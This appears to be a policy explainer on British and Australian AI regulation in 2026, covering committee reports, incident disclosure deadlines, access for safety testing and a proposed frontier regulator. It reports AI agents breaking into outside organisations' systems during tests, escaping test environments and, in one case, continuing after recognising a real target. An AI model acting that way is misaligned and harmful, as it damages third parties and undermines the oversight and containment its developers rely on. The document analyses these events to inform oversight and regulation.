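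The proposals do not settle who would compensate her. Larkspur made a general-purpose model and could hardly have tested it for every employer's use, but it could have warned customers that the model was bad at judging why people stop working. The parcel company might be at fault if it made the tool too sensitive. Under the committee's own principle, most of the responsibility probably belongs to the software firm, which is neither the large developer nor the deployer.

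### Whether current law can cope

The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex, but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The ICO's view is largely right for someone in Dana's position. Because the tool uses personal data, the ICO could investigate the parcel company and use its new powers to demand a technical report, which might reveal the false accusations. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on automated decisions. The committee's proposal on human review doesn't need an AI act either, because ministers can strengthen those safeguards through regulations under existing data protection law, which could help Dana years before a new regulator opened.

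The ICO's argument is weaker for harms that do not involve personal data, and for dangerous products that a regulator should stop before anyone uses them. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about foundation models. He also said it was often hard to tell where in a supply chain an AI agent made a decision, or even whether it did so in Britain.

If the EHRC cannot afford to use its present powers fully, new statutory powers will achieve little without more money. A central AI body would also need the kind of technical specialists that existing regulators are trying to hire.

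### Small firms and a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a bill that did not place unjustified burdens on businesses. That will be hardest to achieve with prior approval. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, pointed out that companies keep updating AI systems after releasing them. If every update needed fresh approval, a software firm with ten employees would bear a much heavier burden than a rival with a compliance department. Approving planned updates in advance, as the FDA already does for medical devices, would reduce the problem.

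Under present law, small firms that buy AI are already responsible for faults they cannot inspect. Requiring developers to share their test results would make it easier for these firms to do their own checks. A new law might therefore help small businesses that use AI but burden those that build it.

On 4 June, three months before the report, peers debated the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, described young job applicants whom software rejects without their knowledge. He wanted AI principles in law and "AI responsible officers" in businesses, which would extend something like the senior managers regime beyond finance.

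Lord Harper preferred a short act that would oblige existing regulators to apply such principles. This is close to the "due regard" duty that the previous Conservative government, in which he served, postponed in 2023. Parliament could pass the act fairly quickly, but it would not give Dana a new right or impose a new duty on the software firm.

The peers disagreed most clearly about whether to have a single regulator. Lord Markham thought no single body could regulate AI in fields as different as health, education and defence. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued that lawyers faced the same questions about bias, transparency and confidentiality as everyone else. He therefore wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector and preferably under one regulator.

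In February, Breeze had suggested a way to combine the two when he said Ofcom would want any central body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Dana could then complain in one place, and a specialist regulator could handle her case.

Lord Young of Acton feared that more red tape would favour large companies over new ones, and wanted international rules instead, starting with the United States. Technology companies had also told the Joint Committee they would welcome more consistent global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. But the United States had no federal AI law for Britain to match.

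Britain has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The committee asked for a timetable for ratification, although the three regulators had said they did not expect the convention to add to their powers.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe thought Britain needed a longer public debate first and proposed a commission like the Warnock committee on human fertilisation and embryology. That committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the resulting act in 1990. AI used in hiring and discipline could affect a great many people during a similar six-year gap.

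Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, said that regulators understood the risks in their own sectors. In January, ministers had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Lord Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Workplace discipline is close to being such a field, because no regulator supervises employers' disciplinary decisions in general, although the ICO and the EHRC can examine parts of Dana's case.

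### The government's reply

Ministers were due to answer the Joint Committee by 14 November. Late that month, Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that the deadline had passed "with no commitments", which could mean that ministers had not replied or that their reply promised nothing. The campaign group and other organisations wrote to the Prime Minister and the AI minister to express "deep concern".

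The Treasury Committee had also waited more than two months for replies, which it published almost three months after its report. The Joint Committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had already criticised the government's lack of urgency, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. He said a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving sector meant noticing growing risks too late.

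## April to October 2026: incidents and restricted access test the regimes

Between April and July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The companies had not intended this, and the known damage was limited. But the companies or their contractors held most of the evidence, so outsiders usually learned of a breach only when a company chose to disclose it. In September it also became clear that Britain's access to new models could depend on another government.

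### Four breaches and who learned of them

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in July. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI worked out the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

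OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff found agents misbehaving in a test after a security alert, but decided to let the test continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's research systems. Staff took the system offline, made repairs and resumed security testing on 7 July, a day before agents reached the public internet. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

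OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

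Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular, which had also worked on the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, told Google about the breaches at the end of July. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had not damaged them. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. It also said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, which gives no date for the notification.

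In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Google's May test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | May | 18 June |
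| Company knew | 20 July | 24 July | End of July | By 12 August |
| Victim or government told | 20 July | 27 July for two, later for the third | Date not published | 10 September |
| Public learned | 16 July of the breach, 21 July of OpenAI's role | 30 July | 18 September | About 24 September |
| Legal duty to disclose | Possibly, under EU law | Unclear | Unclear | No AI-specific duty in Australia |

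The entries on legal duties are uncertain because existing laws fit these events poorly. The EU's reporting duty may not cover models still in testing, although a Commission official thought it applied to the Hugging Face breach. California's reporting duty mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or reveal a catastrophic risk. Ordinary data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know that anyone has broken in.

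### What a reporting deadline would have changed

The delay before a victim hears of a breach has two parts. Let t₁ be the time the developer takes to discover the breach, and t₂ the time it then takes to tell the victim:

total delay = t₁ + t₂

Most legal deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so they limit only t₂. The table applies a 72-hour limit, like New York's, to each breach, on the assumption that the law covers the event and requires the developer to tell the victim.

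| | Before discovery (t₁) | After discovery (t₂) | Actual total | Total with a 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days | 88–117 days |
| Google | About 2–3 months | Unknown | Unknown | At most 3 days after discovery |
| Medicare | 55 days | 29 days | 84 days | 58 days |

The Anthropic figures are ranges because there is no exact date in April. They rest on the assumption that the victim was one of the two organisations Anthropic reached on 27 July. The Medicare total runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the warning. Using Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days.

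A 72-hour deadline would clearly have helped only in the Medicare case, where it would have shortened the delay by 26 days. California's 15-day limit would have shortened it by 14 days. At Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, almost all the delay came before the company knew what its models had done.

A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage companies from looking. Anthropic found its breaches because it chose to search old records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the same way. A less careful developer might never have looked, so its deadline would never have started. A law would therefore need to require developers to monitor their tests and keep the records, and penalize those that do not.

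OpenAI's later conduct suggests that better monitoring can help a company report breaches much sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitored models in real time while training them. He said this had let it warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its old records, about 50 petabytes of data. A company with less money might need much longer to complete such a search.

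The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. All four breaches happened while a company was training or testing a model, so a law that covered only released models might have set no deadline for reporting them. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, whether or not the developer has released it. They could also cover near misses. OpenAI would then have had to report that agents had taken over one of its own systems, which it discovered on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator might not have acted in time, but it could have asked why testing was about to resume.

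The law must also specify who receives the report. A developer that tells an authority in California within 72 hours may not have told a health agency in Canberra. The authority may also want to keep the report confidential while the victim repairs its systems, so a deadline for reporting to officials does not guarantee that the public will learn of the incident.

### What the companies did without a legal duty

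Much of what the public knows about these breaches comes from investigations and documents that the companies could have kept private. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved. Anthropic began arranging a review by METR, with access to all the transcripts, and encouraged other developers to examine their own records.

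OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their independent review therefore excluded earlier warnings, which OpenAI described in its own report, and the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team had logged at least two weeks before the reports appeared. Australia did not hear about the breach for another 15 days. A public investigator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine.

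The companies also stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI also paused development for two weeks. These decisions are good evidence that developers sometimes stop work without a legal order.

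The pauses are weaker evidence that developers will stop in time. OpenAI's staff had decided on 27 June to let a test continue, and the larger shutdowns came after the victim of a breach had already made it public. Each company also decided what its pause covered and when to end it.

In Britain, members of the House of Lords proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down AI systems or data centres that threatened essential services, but the government rejected the proposal. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent misuse elsewhere. That is true of a model running abroad, but a domestic power could still protect a British hospital from a system connected to the hospital's network.

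Anthropic's and Google's voluntary disclosures are unusually comparable. Irregular had worked on both companies' tests, models in both sets of tests had gained internet access by mistake, and both companies knew by the end of July. Anthropic announced its breaches six days after finding them. Google took about seven weeks to disclose, and did so only after a newspaper had the story. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a lapse.

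Google had some reason to treat its case as less serious. It said that Gemini had stopped in all three breaches, whereas one of Anthropic's models had continued after recognising that it was probably attacking a real system. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google also argued its safety checks had worked as intended. Others might have agreed, but the public could not judge the case for seven weeks.

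### Australia before the Medicare breach

The Medicare breach affected a government that had recently considered and rejected binding AI rules. In November 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, based on an option in the government's paper on mandatory guardrails. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) also recommends that the list of high-risk uses explicitly include general-purpose models.

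In 2025 the Australian government dropped its plans for an AI act and relied on existing law and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. Britain's approach was much the same. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described existing protections as strong but promised to keep assessing whether the law was suitable for AI.

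Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, changed course in July 2026 and promised national AI standards in law, with a bill in early 2027. His main proposals concerned data centres' use of energy and water, and payment for artists whose work trains AI. On 20 August Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI and the adequacy of existing law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

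Ministers decided to legislate before they knew about the Medicare breach, so it cannot have prompted that decision. The breach had a much clearer effect on what they later decided to include in the legislation.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI emailed its warning at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to the address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare's payments, provided for public security tip-offs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traced the response from almost 100 pages of government messages. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening.

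The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. By then officials were also worried about publicity. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Albanese announced the breach about five days later.

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government's part also matters when designing a law. A company could meet a strict deadline by emailing an inbox that nobody reads at night. Officials who receive a report may also have reasons to control the news, particularly when the report reveals a weakness in a government website.

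### The hearing of 6 October

The joint committee questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon began by apologising and said the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

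Kwon said the warning was late because OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for other technicians. He now thought the company should give notice even with only partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it.

There were reasons to establish the facts first, since an inaccurate warning could cause needless alarm and the review covered a vast number of test runs. But a short message in August saying that an agent had probably entered the portal would have let the agency inspect its own records. The agency could also have closed the weakness before someone with worse intentions found it.

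Public hearings can also help legislators compare companies. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The committee had no obvious way to check this. OpenAI said it would support compulsory reporting, which Kwon thought would give companies clear expectations.

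The hearing had nearly all the parts of accountability as Bovens defines it. OpenAI explained its conduct to elected representatives, who questioned it and passed judgment. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But the immediate consequence was embarrassment, and in November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

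### Australia's plan for a regulator

On 10 November the Australian government announced that its AI bill would include binding safety duties for developers of frontier models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) listed the main proposals. Developers would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, could impose "significant penalties".

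The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the incident. These included considering compulsory reports with set deadlines and exploring protections for companies that report near misses. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

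Together these measures would turn most of what OpenAI had done voluntarily into enforceable duties. However, the government has not decided which models and companies the duties will cover, how quickly a developer must report, how large the penalties will be or when the duties will begin. It expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Piper Alderman noted that the announcement did not limit how officials could use the information in an incident report. Companies may write much less useful reports if they fear prosecutors will use them as evidence.

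Staffing is another difficulty. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified assessors and investigators, and how it would know they were capable. The government wants developers to train models in Australia, partly because it expects this to give authorities more access and influence. That might make a regulator more effective, but a developer planning large investments would also have more bargaining power.

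Albanese acknowledged that the breach's direct effects were minor. It still had unusual political force, because the victim was the government and Australians value Medicare highly. Many were already uneasy about AI. In an August survey that The Straits Times cited, 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

### British testers and Mythos 5.1

Britain's voluntary regime faced a different problem when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to a *Financial Times* report described in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

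AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic had announced that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

The White House's role is less certain. In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The story relied on two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the report. Anthropic declined to comment.

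The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with its partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The security concern is reasonable, since a model that is good at finding security flaws may find them in American networks. Whether the policy applied to every model is harder to assess, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. The US government may have finished its own tests first, or it may have applied the policy unevenly.

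The American government could also do more than make requests. In June it had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both.

According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), *The Telegraph* reported in October that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all the models, so his statement did not establish whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

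The Indian Express reported Narayan as saying that countries relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the government's conversations with Washington would enable AISI to test the latest models.

A British statute might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament can require a developer to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this model to British organisations. Even if Anthropic had wanted to offer it, an American export ban would have forced the company to choose between breaking American law and staying out of the British market. A formal agreement between the two governments would address the problem more directly, though a president could still withdraw from it.

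The dispute also complicates the British government's 2024 test of whether it could be confident in voluntary measures. Ministers had been thinking mainly of developers' willingness to cooperate, but a developer willing to give AISI a model may still withhold it at its own government's request.

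## November 2026: a Commons committee's plan for frontier AI oversight

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed replacing Britain's voluntary oversight of frontier developers with a law. In *Guardrails for growth*, it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator to enforce it. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, which means much of the pressure on the Labour government came from its own party.

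The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that economic growth depends on regulating AI, because people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Ministers had long worried that regulation would slow growth. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure uses the top of the OECD's range, 1.3 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth. At the bottom of the range, 0.4 points, the gain would be nearer £12 billion. Neither figure measures what safeguards would contribute, and most British financial firms were already using AI without an AI law. The committee had better evidence that existing oversight was weak than that growth depends on regulation.

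### The October evidence

The committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 22 September. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, told them that recent warnings had shown Britain's policies were "not yet fit for the future", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The hearing was on 13 October, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses in three panels.

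Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that some internal research and forecasts had never been released. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous". Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, also reported that Adler conceded the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. His evidence was therefore a better guide to OpenAI's conduct before he left than to its conduct in October 2026.

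The developers disagreed about whether they needed a law. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said safety rules should be compulsory. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some compulsory rules, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a binding framework and said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing regulators for individual sectors.

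AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that it could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, said the whole regime was voluntary for now.

Byrne told *Wired* that he had wanted the hearing to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He had evidently made up his mind beforehand, which makes the hearing less convincing as a neutral inquiry. But the officials, who had strong reason to defend the existing regime, described its limits much as its critics did. The committee agreed its report four weeks later.

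### Risk limits, access and verification

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The first was the lack of any official definition of unacceptable harm or excessive risk. According to SCL, developers assured MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each applies its own threshold. If one company's threshold is a 1% chance of disaster and another's is 5%, both can honestly give that assurance. The committee wanted ministers to set the thresholds.

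OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the problem. Duff Gordon told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and presented the decision as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. But OpenAI itself decided how much refusing was enough, and a competitor whose model had the same test results could have released it.

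AISI can examine a model before release only if the developer hands it over. The committee proposed requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A bill would need to define this term more precisely than developers defined the "priority access" they promised at Bletchley. In its September letters, the committee had also asked about access to training data, which could help evaluators check whether a developer had trained a model on the tests it later passed.

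The committee's plan would let the regulator require a developer to submit its safety claims to an outside check, which nobody in Britain can do now. The bill would also have to settle who chooses the evaluator. Rif Saurous of METR, the research group that examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, told a hearing in California that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers to get more work.

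Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes one remedy from an expert panel, which suggested that the state license evaluators and consider assigning them to companies itself. California's governor published the panel's recommendations on the same day as the Commons report. Britain has an extra reason to copy the panel's idea, because the committee hopes that British firms will export their skill in checking AI systems, and those firms would depend on developers around the world for their income.

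### Training, containment and evidence before release

Britain has no AI-specific controls on how a company trains a model, uses it internally or keeps it from escaping. After the year's break-ins during training and testing, the committee wanted safeguards to apply throughout development and proposed letting the regulator pause high-risk training and testing. The committee's plan is clearer than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model that escapes from a test.

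The regulator can only pause a training run it knows about, so a bill would also need to make developers announce their largest runs in advance, or at least report warning signs as they appear. It would also help to require developers, as the Californian panel suggested, to show that they could shut a model down in an emergency and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

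A company can also release a model in Britain without showing any public body that it is safe. The committee wanted a compulsory safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before anyone deploys a high-risk system. This would do more than a right of access, because the developer would have to substantiate its claims before release. If the state only has a right to inspect, a model can go on sale before inspectors have finished examining it.

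The assessment would apply only to systems designated as high-risk. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), MPs had asked whether companies should decide which models were powerful enough to need independent testing. If they should not, the regulator must be able to designate a model before the company has finished testing it. Otherwise a company could avoid the assessment by underestimating what its model can do.

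### Incident reports, stopping a model and irreversible release

No British law specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents, and the committee wanted a duty to report both these incidents and near misses. OpenAI had already told MPs it would accept compulsory reporting, so this is probably the least controversial proposal.

Much depends on what counts as an incident. In its September questions, the committee mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves without permission or get round safeguards, as well as signs that human control may be failing. These are the events a regulator would most want to hear about before anyone gets hurt. But testers deliberately provoke some of them every day, so the bill could require immediate reports of unexpected events and a periodic summary of the rest.

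The committee also wanted the regulator to have powers to delay or prohibit a release and to suspend a service already in use. British officials have none of these powers under AI law. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs they would act on convincing evidence of danger from AISI or the intelligence agencies. The promise is useful, but it leaves the company to decide which evidence is convincing when it may be losing money for every week of delay.

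Both companies also admitted that they do not always control a model that another firm hosts. If a cloud company runs a copy for a hundred British businesses, an order that names only the developer might leave that copy running, so the regulator would need power over hosts as well.

Even that power would come too late for a model whose weights are public. Developers currently need no permission to publish weights in Britain, and the committee called for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. The regulator would have only one chance to get the decision right, which justifies stricter tests than for a closed model of the same capability. The rule should still allow for the benefits of open models, which small firms can run cheaply and outside researchers can study without the developer's permission.

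### Liability and whistleblowers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had found in September that British law often makes the organisation that uses an AI system liable for faults that began with the developer. The Commons committee wanted a clear liability regime for the whole supply chain and ways for individuals to get redress. It also asked ministers to ensure that suitable criminal offences covered harmful misuse of AI and activities that enable it.

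A California case may show how far AI developers are liable under ordinary law. In the week the committee reported, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A ruling would not bind British courts, but it could help ministers decide how much new law they need.

The committee's last concern was for employees who report dangers. Its witnesses described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. Existing British law protects workers who disclose certain problems, including breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health and safety. It less clearly protects an employee who reveals only that a company has broken its own voluntary safety policy. Giving these policies legal force would make such an employee's position much stronger, even before Parliament wrote any new whistleblowing rules.

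Four days before the hearing, OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety and feared that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking out, but outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

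The protected channels the committee proposed would help in such disputes, because an employee could give a regulator confidential evidence without publishing it. The Californian panel wanted to extend its state's protections to contractors and former employees. Britain should probably do the same, since developers use outside firms to run some of their most dangerous tests.

### Separating the tester from the regulator

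Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. AISI might find, for example, that a model helps an untrained person complete 8 of the 20 steps needed to make a pathogen. It could explain how reliable that result is and which steps matter most. Ministers would then decide whether the model was too dangerous, and the regulator would make the developer comply with their decision.

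The arrangement makes it easier to know whom to blame. Parliament can question ministers about setting a lax limit and the regulator about failing to enforce one. The committee also wanted firms and the public to know how to challenge each limit and what evidence lay behind it. This would help protect against ministers setting weak limits to attract investment, provided they published as much of AISI's advice as security allowed.

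The best argument for separating AISI from the regulator is that developers may tell AISI more if it cannot punish them. AISI works with developers on research and helps them find weaknesses in their safeguards. If it were also the regulator, it might have to judge a safeguard that its own staff had helped design. In aviation, Britain already has one body that investigates accidents without assigning blame and another that regulates airlines. Separation would also spare AISI's researchers months of preparing legal cases.

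In December 2025, LabourList published the opposite view, that AISI's technical expertise made it well placed to become the regulator. Combining testing and regulation would avoid recruiting a second group of specialists, and the people who found a danger could act on it the same day. The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and supervises their developers. The body proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights would have tested AI systems and had the power to order their withdrawal.

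The choice depends largely on what AISI would do with a confidential finding. If AISI had to tell the regulator everything, developers would have little reason to be more open with it than with the regulator. If it could keep a serious danger to itself, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be unsafe. A reasonable compromise would let AISI keep ordinary research results confidential but require it to report any sign that a model had crossed one of the ministers' limits. The regulator could then have a fixed number of days to act or explain why it had not. With that rule, keeping AISI separate from the regulator seems better, mainly because a new enforcement role could damage AISI's existing relationships with developers.

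The Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its first interim report on 16 December 2025. Its 85 recommendations included measures to establish AI governing bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. Ireland had less need to design a frontier regulator because the European Commission already supervises developers of general-purpose models in the EU, while Britain has to create those powers itself.

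### Five approaches together

The committee thought a frontier safety law would not be enough, and listed five approaches that Britain may need to combine. It considered each limited on its own, and the table gives the main difficulty with relying on each one alone.

| Approach | Difficulty if used alone |
|---|---|
| Targeted laws and regulations for known risks | Legislators cannot target a danger that nobody has foreseen |
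| A general duty on developers to prevent harm | Companies may not know what the duty requires until a court or regulator decides |
| Digital rights, with protections and remedies | Individuals usually have to discover the harm and complain after it has happened |
| Criminal offences for misusing models | Police may be unable to find or arrest an offender abroad, and many accidents involve no criminal |
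| International cooperation and a convention | Negotiations may take years, and some governments may not join |

The approaches partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A general duty can cover a danger the targeted rules missed, and the targeted rules clarify for companies what the duty means in common cases. A criminal offence deters people from attacking a hospital, but the developer also needs a reason to make the attack difficult.

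Using all five at once could also cause confusion, because a single cyberattack might lead to a regulator's investigation, a criminal prosecution and a claim for compensation, each with its own definition of harm. The committee therefore asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. Its proposals for a regulator are much more developed than this wider programme, and ministers could introduce them first, since inspections of frontier models shouldn't have to wait until every question about digital rights is settled.

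### One model from training to suspension

Suppose Parliament has passed the bill and Larkspur, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, is training a new model in Manchester. Ministers have set a limit for cyberattacks. A model with its safeguards on must not break into a standard mock hospital network in more than 1% of attempts.

During training, an agent escapes its test environment and reaches another of Larkspur's systems. The escape harms no one outside the company, but Larkspur has to report it as a near miss. The regulator pauses the cybersecurity tests and lets the rest of the training continue. Three weeks later, independent evaluators confirm that Larkspur has fixed the fault, and the tests resume.

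Larkspur then submits its safety assessment. Its staff have run the hospital test 100 times and the model has never succeeded. This sounds convincing but proves fairly little. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds exactly 1% of the time would still get through 100 of them without a success more than a third of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The regulator asks the independent evaluators for 300 attempts. A model at the limit would produce no successes in that many attempts only about 5% of the time, so finding none would be much better evidence. The evaluators record no successes, and the regulator allows the release.

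Four months later, Larkspur updates the model so that it can work for much longer without help. The managers call this a minor improvement and do not ask for a new assessment. AISI finds in its own research that the updated model is better at hacking, and alerts the regulator. The regulator treats the update as a material change, which triggers a reassessment. This time the evaluators record 9 successes in 300 attempts, or 3%. A model with a true success rate at the 1% limit would record 9 or more successes less than once in 200 such tests.

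The regulator orders Larkspur to suspend the updated version and return customers to the old one, so that hospitals still have the service. It sends the same order to a cloud company that hosts a copy. Larkspur challenges the order, arguing that the mock network is easier to attack than a real one. The update stays suspended during the challenge, because an attack on a hospital could do more harm than a few weeks' delay.

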